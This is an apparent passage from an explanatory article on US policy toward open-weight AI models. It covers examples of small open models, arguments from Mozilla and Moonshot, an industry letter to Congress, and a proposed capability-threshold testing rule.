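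Open models also give people a tool that no company can take away. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants on phones without a signal. A model that fits on a phone is far below any threshold under discussion, so a law on frontier models could leave both projects unaffected. Moonshot's argument, which does apply to strong models, is that open access helps defenders, such as people who maintain old software that rarely gets a security review. Attackers gain the same ability, so the benefit depends on whether defenders use it first.

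These arguments have had political support. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes a July letter in which 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, so it gains when more people run them. According to Mozilla, policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open models over the summer and decided against it.

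A US rule that bound only American publishers could block Amazon's Ergo and leave American businesses with K3.1 Pro, a stronger Chinese model that is 84 days ahead. Congress could avoid this by setting a capability threshold and requiring the same test for every open model above it that an American company hosts or sells access to, whoever published the model.
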